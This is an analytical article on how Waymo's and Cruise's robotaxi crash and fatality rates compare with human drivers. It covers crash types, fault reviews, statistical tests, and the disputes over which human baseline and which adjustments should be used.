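| Secondary crash (follows from an earlier one) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 crashes avoided, far more than any other type. They usually begin with someone running a light, missing a sign or misjudging a gap. Software that doesn't drink, text or speed should make fewer of these mistakes, but that alone can't explain a 96% reduction in intersection crashes. When two cars collide, the other driver is often the one who made the mistake. A car that made no mistakes but never reacted to anyone else's would avoid perhaps half of these crashes, so Waymo's cars must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other people start.

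They have a chance to do so because a car coming from the side is often visible for a second or two, long enough to brake. Waymo tested this in simulation by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one driver or the other with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A company's simulation of its own product is weak evidence by itself, but the record on real streets now agrees with it. Carol Flannagan, a traffic safety researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), called the intersection results "particularly positive" because intersections remain so dangerous, especially for people outside cars.

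Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, by 48%, because a car waiting at a red light can do very little about the driver behind it. Every two-vehicle crash of this kind has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers are in each position equally often. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but was hit as often as human drivers are, would have 50% fewer of these crashes, which is close to the observed reduction.

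Teoh and colleagues could separate rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second estimate comes from 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Neither set of figures shows other drivers running into Waymo's cars more often than into each other, as would be expected if the cars braked so unpredictably that they invited rear-end crashes.

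Airbag deployments follow a similar pattern. In the roughly 80 Waymo crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, the Waymo's own airbag opened in only about 13. For human drivers, the airbag is in their own car about two-thirds of the time. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so a car that drives into another is more likely to set off its own than a car hit from behind. The types of airbag crash that have fallen least are also those in which another vehicle usually comes at the Waymo. There were 19 secondary crashes against an expected 30, and 9 head-on crashes against an expected 13. Neither difference is statistically significant.

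Waymo's cars have had almost no single-vehicle crashes. None of these crashes set off an airbag, compared with the 54 expected from the baseline. Many single-vehicle crashes are caused by speeding, drunk or drowsy drivers, and a computer doesn't get drunk or drowsy.

The figures for people outside cars are based on fewer crashes. The seven pedestrian cases probably include the child a Waymo hit near a school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating that collision. For cyclists, Waymo's estimate is more reliable than the institute's, which was based on only three crashes.

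Many of the crashes Waymo reports are much milder than any of these. Of the crashes without pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

### Who caused the worst crashes

Waymo's crash rates include every qualifying crash, whoever caused it. To find out who did, Understanding AI read the federal reports on all Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Its article *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* covers 38 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025, and its later review covers 45 between mid-February and mid-August 2025.

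| What happened | July 2024 to February 2025 | February to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo | 16 | 24 |
| Someone ran into the back of a moving Waymo | 8 | 7 |
| Someone entered the Waymo's path or hit it at an intersection | 5 | 6 |
| A Waymo passenger opened a door into someone | 3 | 3 |
| Possibly no contact with the Waymo | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility unclear or shared | 3 | 4 |
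| Clear fault in the Waymo | 1 | 1 |

In nearly half of the 83 crashes, the Waymo was standing still when another vehicle hit it. The reviews found a clear fault in the Waymo in only two crashes. In Los Angeles in December 2024, a Waymo pushed a plastic crate into the path of a scooter rider, who fell. The other fault was a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. A front wheel came off a moving Waymo in Austin in May 2025, and a passenger suffered a minor injury.

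The unclear cases include three in which another car turned left across the Waymo's path, and three in which a vehicle scraped a stopped Waymo while passing it in a tight space. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked for a cat but still hit it, and several cars behind ran into the Waymo and each other. A better driver might have seen the cat sooner and slowed more gently, but the report has too little detail to tell.

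Door openings caused two of the seven crashes with significant injuries in the later review, and such crashes are hard to judge by asking who drove badly. Waymo's cars sound a warning when a passenger is about to step out into traffic, but a cyclist who sued the company in 2025 alleged that the car was illegally parked and gave no alert. Waymo denied the claim. Taxis with human drivers have the same problem because they also stop often at the kerb, but where a robotaxi stops still affects safety.

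The reviews rely mainly on Waymo's own accounts, as Understanding AI acknowledges. Teoh and colleagues also relied on such accounts, but three researchers coded each one. They judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 of its 64 police-reportable driverless crashes and possibly in another 5, or 8% to 16% of them. Police-recorded crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so if one driver is responsible for each crash, the average human driver is responsible for about 56% of the crashes they are in. Combined with Waymo's lower overall crash rate, this implies that its cars cause roughly 91% to 96% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers do.

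Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on Waymo's own accounts of its crashes, since other people decide whether to claim and adjusters decide who pays. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25 million driverless miles up to July 2024. They found two open claims for bodily injury and nine claims for property damage, where human drivers would have produced about 26 and 78 successful claims. One of the injury claims arose from a police chase in which the fleeing car hit other vehicles and two pedestrians, so an adjuster is unlikely to blame the Waymo. The reductions were almost as large when compared with people driving recent car models, at 90% for bodily injury and 86% for property damage.

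The worst crashes since June 2026 follow the same pattern. The Machine Record describes three of them. In Los Angeles in July, a car struck a pedestrian, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo. In September, a speeding SUV travelling against the traffic hit a Waymo head-on in the same city, according to the federal report. A month later in Atlanta, a speeding car struck an SUV, then hit a Waymo that was stopping to avoid it. All three reports list serious injuries.

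*Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported another crash on 16 November that left one person, reportedly the driver of an oncoming car, with life-threatening injuries. According to The Machine Record, that car had hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection and pushed it into the other.

If police reports confirm that all these injuries were serious, the total would rise from 3 to at least 8. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury anywhere in the crash sequence, so the pedestrian in Los Angeles counts, and both cars in Phoenix count because the rate is of crashed vehicles. At 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported in June, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers would rise by about 17 over the same months. The reduction would then be about 89% rather than 95%.

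### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the national rate. They used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

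The fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is less deadly than human drivers, who have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If it were exactly as deadly as they are, it would average 1.09 × *n* / 100 million deaths over *n* miles, and the Poisson formula puts the chance of having none at e^(−expected deaths). That chance falls to 5% when the expected number of deaths reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 3.0 / 1.09 × 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

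The required mileage grows with every death. After one death, the fleet must have driven about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and after two, about 578 million. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. The national rate behind it is also the wrong baseline, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Teoh and colleagues provide a better-matched baseline. On ordinary streets in four urban areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895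 times over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 times per million miles. That is about twice the rate RAND used, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts as two involvements. At that rate, a fleet without a fatal crash would need only 136 million miles to pass RAND's test.

### The fatal crashes

Police and news reports describe three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. The earliest happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding vehicle ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in one of the other cars and injured five more people. NBC Bay Area reported, citing federal records, that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

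On 14 September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist died in Tempe. A Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner, according to Waymo's federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) adds that a Chevrolet Camaro struck the motorcyclist seconds later and drove off.

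The most recent was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. A man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. According to Waymo's account in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the empty car was driving at 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet away and began to slow. It had slowed to about 5 mph when an SUV travelling at 35 mph threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane, where he struck the car's left rear side. Axios cites a Forbes report that police found nobody at fault.

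In all three cases, another vehicle started the crash or struck the person who died. These cases still belong in the comparison, because the figure for human drivers also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a light.

### Testing the record on deaths

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the June 2026 data, while Dallas is outside both its dates and its five areas. At 0.022 fatal involvements per million miles, human drivers would have had an expected 6.0 over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two. If its true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be

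e^(−6.0) × (1 + 6.0 + 6.0² / 2) = 0.062

or about 6%. The best single estimate is that Waymo has two-thirds fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to about 20% more. This is moderate evidence of an advantage, just short of the usual 5% standard.

A little more driving could change the result. With two fatal crashes, the chance drops below 5% at 286 million miles, which Waymo probably passed in July. Including the Dallas crash raises the requirement to 352 million. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have reached that in mid-November if there had been no more fatal crashes. A fourth fatal crash would have raised the requirement to 415 million. Because one crash can change the result, neither a pass nor a failure should carry much weight. Repeating the test every few weeks until it passes also makes a pass by chance more likely.

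Waymo's record would look better if we counted only the crashes its fleet caused. Human drivers might cause about half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, which would be three over this distance, and Waymo appears to have caused none. At the human rate, the chance of causing none is about 5%. But this test was chosen after the circumstances of the crashes were known, and it depends on judgements of fault, which a simple count of fatal crashes doesn't require.

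Among human drivers, about one serious crash in ten appears to be fatal. For Waymo the share would be two in three, since both of its fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. With such small numbers, the difference could be luck. Waymo's serious injury count could also be missing cases, since a death attracts police and press attention while an injury may stay "unknown". Or the crashes Waymo's cars can't avoid may be unusually violent, because they tend to involve drivers going very fast. The 95% reduction in serious crashes should not be taken as an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

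### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

In March 2018, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. According to Visual Expert, the safety monitor at the wheel was driving that test circuit for the 73rd time. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the monitor had been looking at a phone.

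Uber had driven only about 2 million test miles by the end of 2017. Even if it had reached 3 million by March, human drivers would have had only about a 6% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have about a 6% chance of matching Waymo's record of two deaths in 271 million miles. The evidence from Uber's one death that its cars were worse than human drivers was therefore no stronger than the evidence from Waymo's record that its cars are better. The investigation gave much stronger grounds for concern about Uber, because it showed that the car had seconds to brake for a person in front of it and failed to do so.

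## The dispute over the human baseline

Waymo puts the human crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) puts it at 1.27. The results quoted for the city also differ, with Waymo reporting 90% fewer crashes than human drivers and IIHS reporting 35% fewer. These percentages cover different kinds of crashes and use human crash rates from different areas.

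### Two results for San Francisco

All the rates here are crashed vehicles per million miles on roads other than freeways:

| Comparison | Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Bay Area, to June 2026 | Any injury | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| IIHS, San Francisco urban area, 2022–2024 | Injury | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |
| IIHS, San Francisco urban area, 2022–2024 | Police-reportable | 2.40 | 1.56 | 35% |

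The 35% includes crashes that only damaged property. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in injury crashes. They had data on only five Waymo injury crashes in San Francisco, so the 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 92%, and includes Waymo's own result.

The 35% is probably too low, because California's crash records leave out many human crashes without injuries. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), the Waymo study behind the company's baselines, explains that police forces must send injury crashes to the state database but don't have to send others. Nationally, about 29% of the cars in police-reported crashes on ordinary streets were in crashes with an injury, compared with 68% in San Francisco County and 53% in IIHS's larger San Francisco area.

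A dense city with many pedestrians may well have a higher share of injury crashes than the country as a whole, but probably not twice as high. If the true share in IIHS's area were 29%, as it is in Phoenix, the human police-reported rate would be about 4.4 instead of 2.40, and Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than the human rate. The true difference is probably between 35% and 64%. Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety page in June 2025, citing the gaps in California's records (Waymo release notes, 2025). The comparison is still in its download files.

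### From 1.27 to 6.71

Published figures account for most of the fivefold gap between the two human injury rates:

| Human injury rate in San Francisco | Per million miles | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, whole urban area, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | |
| San Francisco County only, passenger vehicles, 2022 | 3.98 | × 3.1 |
| With unreported injury crashes added | 5.82 | × 1.46 |
| Weighted towards the districts where Waymo drove up to mid-2024 | 8.03 | × 1.38 |
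| Waymo's Bay Area baseline, June 2026 | 6.71 | × 0.84 |

The choice of area matters more than Waymo's two adjustments combined. IIHS used the federal definition of the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. In 2022, San Francisco County had about 10% of that area's non-freeway miles but 30% of its vehicles in injury crashes. These shares are approximate because the two studies classify vehicles and roads slightly differently.

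During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars kept roughly to San Francisco County. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human baseline covers a wider area, but consider it a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout that area. They also wanted to avoid the assumptions needed to estimate county mileage without freeways. Scanlon and colleagues did make such assumptions, for example by using statewide urban data to estimate passenger vehicles' share of miles driven.

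The county is the better match for judging whether Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the same streets. IIHS calculated a Waymo rate of 0.31, which is 92% lower than the county's unadjusted rate of 3.98. The available comparison least favorable to Waymo uses the company's own, broader count of its injury crashes and IIHS's low human rate. Even then, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 47% below the human rate of 1.27, with an interval of 32% to 60%.

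Published rates can't fully explain the last row of the table. Multiplying the known steps gives 8.03, well above the 6.71 that Waymo now uses. Part of the difference probably comes from Waymo's merger of its Bay Area operations into one service area, announced in June 2026. Its "San Francisco" figures now include quieter places outside the city, and its safety page has no separate rate for the city. A researcher could explain more of the difference with Waymo's downloadable mileage and crash counts for each small area.

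### The location adjustment

Waymo's cars go where passengers want to go, which is often downtown, where human drivers crash more. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, another Waymo study, describe how the company allows for this. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each one. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to Waymo's mileage there:

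baseline = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total Waymo miles

Suppose a city has a quiet district with 2 human injury crashes per million miles and a busy one with 8. If people do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet district, the citywide human rate is 3.5. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the busy one, the human baseline for its mix of driving is 6.5. Weighting the baseline this way does not change the count of Waymo's crashes.

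Chen and colleagues applied this adjustment to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. It raised the baseline human injury rate by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The adjustment doesn't always favour Waymo. It left the baseline for serious injury crashes in Los Angeles almost unchanged, and it lowered the baseline for Waymo's early driving in San Francisco, because the first 100,000 driverless miles there were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. A fixed baseline would therefore have been too easy for Waymo to beat at first and too hard later.

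The cell rates are approximate. Federal road-by-road mileage data leave out many small local streets, but police records include the crashes on them, so a cell with many of these streets can appear more dangerous than it is. Some crash locations are also imprecise, which is why Chen and colleagues didn't use smaller cells. But large cells combine dangerous streets with safe ones, which can hide a real difference between where Waymo and other drivers go.

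Waymo also drives a larger share of its miles at night than human drivers do. In San Francisco, 41% of its miles fell between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% of human miles. Adjusting for the hour alone would raise the human injury rate by 5% and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment by 16%. Waymo's safety page doesn't include this adjustment, because the mileage data it relies on are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a new source of mileage data to build baselines by hour and day. Waymo (2026) describes the results for four areas, where fatal crash rates rise late at night and at weekends.

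A baseline that varies by hour would fairly measure what happens on the road, but Waymo attributes part of the night-time risk to fatigue and impaired driving. Raising the baseline at night would therefore give Waymo more credit because some human drivers are impaired, without showing that its software handles darkness better than a sober driver does.

### The underreporting adjustment

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the true number about 1.47 times the recorded number (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this factor only to nonfatal injury crashes because it assumes that every death is recorded, so the total in San Francisco rises by slightly less, from 3.98 to 5.82.

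The human baseline needs some correction for unreported crashes, because a robotaxi company must report even alleged injuries, while human drivers with minor injuries may exchange details and leave without reporting the crash. The size of the correction is much less certain. The estimate is a national average based on a telephone survey, insurance records and other sources, some of them more than a decade old. Waymo gives no confidence interval for it and acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

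Local evidence suggests that 32% is not too high for San Francisco. The city's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians with severe injuries, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Severe injuries should be the ones people are most likely to report. Waymo does not adjust its serious-injury or airbag baselines for underreporting, so those may be too low.

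Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing injury comparisons both with and without the underreporting adjustment. Without it, Waymo's San Francisco baseline would fall to about 4.6 and its advantage from 90% to 85%. For the whole fleet, removing both the underreporting and location adjustments would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.0, assuming the location adjustment is still about as large as it was in 2024. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 66% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

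### Which Waymo crashes count

Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash sequence. But it leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact, because police records don't count human drivers' vehicles in those situations.

The company widened its injury count in an October 2024 release and thanked two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for their feedback on the release. Until then it had excluded crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. After reviewing the narratives, it added four of these crashes to its earlier record. It also added a case in which a rider fell off a minibike before the bike hit a Waymo.

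In the same release, Waymo introduced the location adjustment, which raised its overall human injury baseline from 2.97 to 3.84. At Waymo's current crash rate, the higher baseline raises the calculated reduction from 77% to 83%.

Teoh and colleagues used a narrower count. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they usually judged that the crash would not have been reported to the police. Across all companies, they excluded 31 of 56 minor-injury crashes for reasons like this. They counted 14 Waymo crashes as injury crashes, but not seven others whose severity was unknown but nonfatal. If all seven injured someone, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 81%.

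These choices help explain why Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 by its own count and 0.31 by IIHS's. The two counts also cover different periods and areas. Waymo's list of individual crashes can't be matched with IIHS's totals, so nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

### The IIHS study

Waymo raises the human crash count to match the more complete reporting of automated cars. Teoh and colleagues instead cut the automated cars' crashes down to those that would probably have appeared in human records. The three researchers each read the reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, and they settled each case by majority, or by discussion when no two agreed. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable, including 80 clear cases and 79 marked "maybe".

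Their overall result, a Waymo crash rate 68% below the human one, hardly depends on how each fleet's driving was divided among the cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%. Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, has almost no statistical weight, since Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles there and 1.9 would be expected at the human rate.

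The method depends on judgement, but the overall conclusion would hold even with large errors in that judgement. Counting only the clear "yes" cases would cut Waymo's reportable driverless crashes from 64 to 25 and put its rate 88% below the human one. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, about 203 of its 372 driverless crashes in the sample would have to be reportable, or 55% instead of the 17% the researchers found. Jang offers a more realistic alternative, using a language model that classified 26.8% of comparable reports as reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be 61% below the human one.

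Teoh and colleagues believe their coding was conservative, because the files mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they called reportable. By their own percentages, though, about 92 of the 577 crashes they called unreportable also had police involvement. That brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 crashes they counted as reportable. This removes one reason for thinking their count was too high, but it doesn't show that the count was too low, because an officer's presence doesn't always lead to a crash report and a driverless car may attract police to a minor bump.

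The human data may also be unreliable. Estimated non-freeway mileage in the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024 while recorded crashes fell slightly, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. Using only the human data from 2022 and 2023 would raise Waymo's advantage there from 35% to 41%.

### Other baselines

Both studies compare Waymo with everyone who drives in an area. Other baselines answer different questions:

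| Baseline | Question | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Liability claims, all cars | How often does the driving lead to claims from other people? | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Liability claims, cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | Could newer cars explain the advantage? | 86% fewer property claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Ride-hail drivers | Do people doing the same job crash more? | No public data for a broad comparison |
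| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the software match people at their best? | Simulation only |

The claims results come from Waymo's study with Swiss Re of 25.3 million driverless miles. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. In the comparison with newer cars, Waymo's advantage shrank by only two percentage points. This comparison matters because Waymo's fleet consists of recent models, and human drivers are harder to outperform when their cars have automatic emergency braking.

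Swiss Re's baseline has its own location adjustment, which weights policyholders' home postal codes by Waymo's mileage in each. People also crash away from home, so the match is only approximate. Chen and colleagues note that the human claims cover all types of road. This probably biases the comparison against Waymo, because human drivers crash less per mile on freeways.

Ride-hail drivers would be an especially useful comparison for robotaxis because they drive similar routes at similar hours and often stop at the kerb. The University of Michigan's Carol Flannagan and colleagues studied 5.6 million miles driven in San Francisco, mostly by ride-hail drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculated 10.5 or 17.6 for all human drivers in the county, depending on how they corrected for unreported crashes. All three figures are meant to include minor crashes,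 but the Michigan study's threshold for counting one is unclear. The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, so the same robotaxi fleet could look good or bad in a comparison of minor crashes, depending on which estimate is used.

Waymo represents attentive drivers with a computer model of a person who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company puts its software and this model through the same simulated conflicts and compares how well they avoid collisions. The model's reaction times come from people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. Waymo can make the model react faster or slower, so it chooses how hard the test is. The test can't produce a human crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and fully attentive.

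### Objections and replies

Waymo's critics often object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues similarly write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on existing traffic, which includes drunk drivers.

That is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one. Still, sober drivers as a group could have an injury crash rate as low as Waymo's only if impaired drivers accounted for more than 82% of the vehicles in injury crashes, which is implausible for alcohol and drugs alone. This argument doesn't work for distraction, because almost everyone is distracted some of the time.

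Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes at Waymo and Cruise involved empty cars. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's study, 66% of the human ones caused an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless share to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. This correction is imperfect because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed.

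Jang's figures also give a rough idea of the effect on Waymo's crash rate. If the empty cars had been carrying people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, injury crashes would have been about 56% more common. The same increase in Waymo's current record would reduce its advantage from 82% to about 72%.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, but they warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. This is the wrong calculation, because the effect depends on what each robotaxi trip replaces. At current rates, a Waymo could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a trip that replaces a walk or a train ride adds to car crashes from the first mile.

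Streetsblog NYC (2026), a street-safety news site, argues that "the data doesn't show citywide benefits" from robotaxis. Robotaxis could still be much safer per mile, because the fleet has been too small to have a visible effect on citywide totals. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, equal to about 1.6% of the miles passenger vehicles drove on the county's ordinary streets in 2022. If all of Waymo's miles had replaced human ones, with 90% fewer injury crashes per mile, the police would have recorded about 48 fewer vehicles in such crashes, out of roughly 3,400. Normal year-to-year variation is larger than that.

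The lack of freeways and snow in Waymo's record doesn't bias the comparison much, because the human baseline also excludes freeways and comes from the same cities, which have little snow. It does limit where the results apply. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives human baselines for future freeway comparisons. Waymo's cars also stop operating in very heavy rain, fog or blowing sand, while the human crash data include people who kept driving. Chen and colleagues say such conditions are rare in Waymo's cities, and they found no human mileage data that would let them correct for the difference.

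Differences in road type are a larger concern for the IIHS comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. The human baseline evidently includes much more driving on fast suburban roads.

Waymo also supplies the mileage for every comparison, including IIHS's. If its cars had the same injury crash rate as human drivers, Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide it. A smaller overstatement would be harder to notice but would distort the comparison less. The crash counts are easier to check, because Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it includes. California's new requirement to report commercial mileage will give regulators a second record, though it will still come from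 the company. David Harkey of IIHS says the current federal system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Some of the critics' comparisons also have flaws. Scanlon and colleagues fault a 2024 study by Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, for comparing crashed automated vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile, which makes human drivers look better. They also object to its use of national crash data, because the human injury rate in San Francisco County is more than three times the national rate.

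Insurers have the separate problem of predicting what claims will cost in cities where a fleet has never driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, argues that they can't simply apply the Swiss Re results to a new place. More than 90% of the driverless miles Jang examined came from three metropolitan areas, and each software update can change the risk. Jang's model, demonstrated on 648 Waymo crash reports from four cities, gives a city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate, and the fleet's record elsewhere gets the rest. The eleven claims in the larger Swiss Re study are too few to set a separate price for each city and software version.

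### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from universities, insurers and industry have tried to settle some of these disputes in advance with RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a checklist of good practices for comparing automated cars with human drivers. John Scanlon of Waymo is its lead author, followed by Eric Teoh and David Kidd of IIHS, so people on both sides of the San Francisco comparison helped write it.

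The checklist recommends making the human and automated data as similar as possible and dealing openly with differences in crash reporting. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash and making cautious choices when the evidence is ambiguous. Waymo cited it when adding injuries of unknown severity to its count, and Teoh and colleagues cited it when including their "maybe" cases.

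Waymo has published an assessment of its methods against the checklist, and work is under way to turn the list into an international standard. Two teams that follow the checklist can still get different numbers, because they can choose different areas and different ways of handling unreported crashes.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect better data as well. They propose standard mileage reports by month and location, a marker for the most complete record of each crash, and the injury scale that police use. These changes would make it much easier to agree on how often automated cars crash, but they would not show how many injury crashes human drivers in San Francisco never report.

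## Cruise and other fleets that publish little mileage

Waymo publishes its mileage, so both sides in the dispute over its record can work from the same figures. Teoh and colleagues note that other operators release no mileage or only very limited figures. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, released too little for outsiders to follow its record over time, though in September 2023 it said that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October one of those cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

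### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise put its first driverless cars on public roads in 2021 and passed one million driverless miles in February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *One million driverless miles*, the latest 100,000 miles took one-seventh as long as the first 100,000, and the company expected to double its total by mid-2023.

Waymo reached a million miles with no driver a month before Cruise did, and published a description of every contact its cars had been in. Cruise at first declined to do the same, according to Templeton's *Waymo And Cruise have Both Hit 1M Miles With No Driver*. It later released a safety record listing 36 collisions. One caused a reported injury, when a car speeding straight ahead in a turn-only lane collided with a Cruise car turning left. Cruise changed its software even though the police blamed the other driver.

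Cruise compared this record with human drivers twice, the second time in Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The last column shows roughly how many collisions the September percentages imply:

| Type of collision | First claim | September 2023 claim | Implied count in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 54% fewer | 65% fewer | 23 |
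| Cruise car the main contributor | 92% fewer | 94% fewer | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer | 3 |

The claims improved because the human baseline rose from a little over 50 crashes per million miles to 64.9. The implied count of 23 collisions is also well below the 36 that Cruise listed. Cruise says it adjusted for the sensitivity of its sensors, which can register the tap of a hand, and it presumably left out contacts that the human study would have missed. This is reasonable, but counting all 36 collisions would make the reduction 45%.

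The injury claim is weaker. The human study treated any crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as serious enough to count. Five of Cruise's collisions involved pedestrians or cyclists, all of whom made contact with a stationary car. With the left-turn crash, at least six collisions would count under that rule, and the reduction would be about half at most. The comparison of main contributors was also uneven, because Cruise judged its own collisions one by one but assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of theirs.

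### The ride-hail baseline

The 64.9 came from a study by Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), conducted with General Motors, Cruise and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The researchers wanted a human crash rate for dense, low-speed streets, including crashes that nobody reports to the police. They limited the rate to Cruise's initial target area in San Francisco, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023).

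Both institutes had fitted instruments to ride-hail cars between 2016 and 2018. Michigan's larger fleet drove 5.4 million miles and had 36.2 detected crashes per million miles. Virginia Tech's fleet had more precise instruments and 50.5 crashes per million, but drove only 416,000 miles. The combined estimate is higher than either because each method missed crashes. Some cars carried both sets of instruments, so the researchers could estimate how many were missed.

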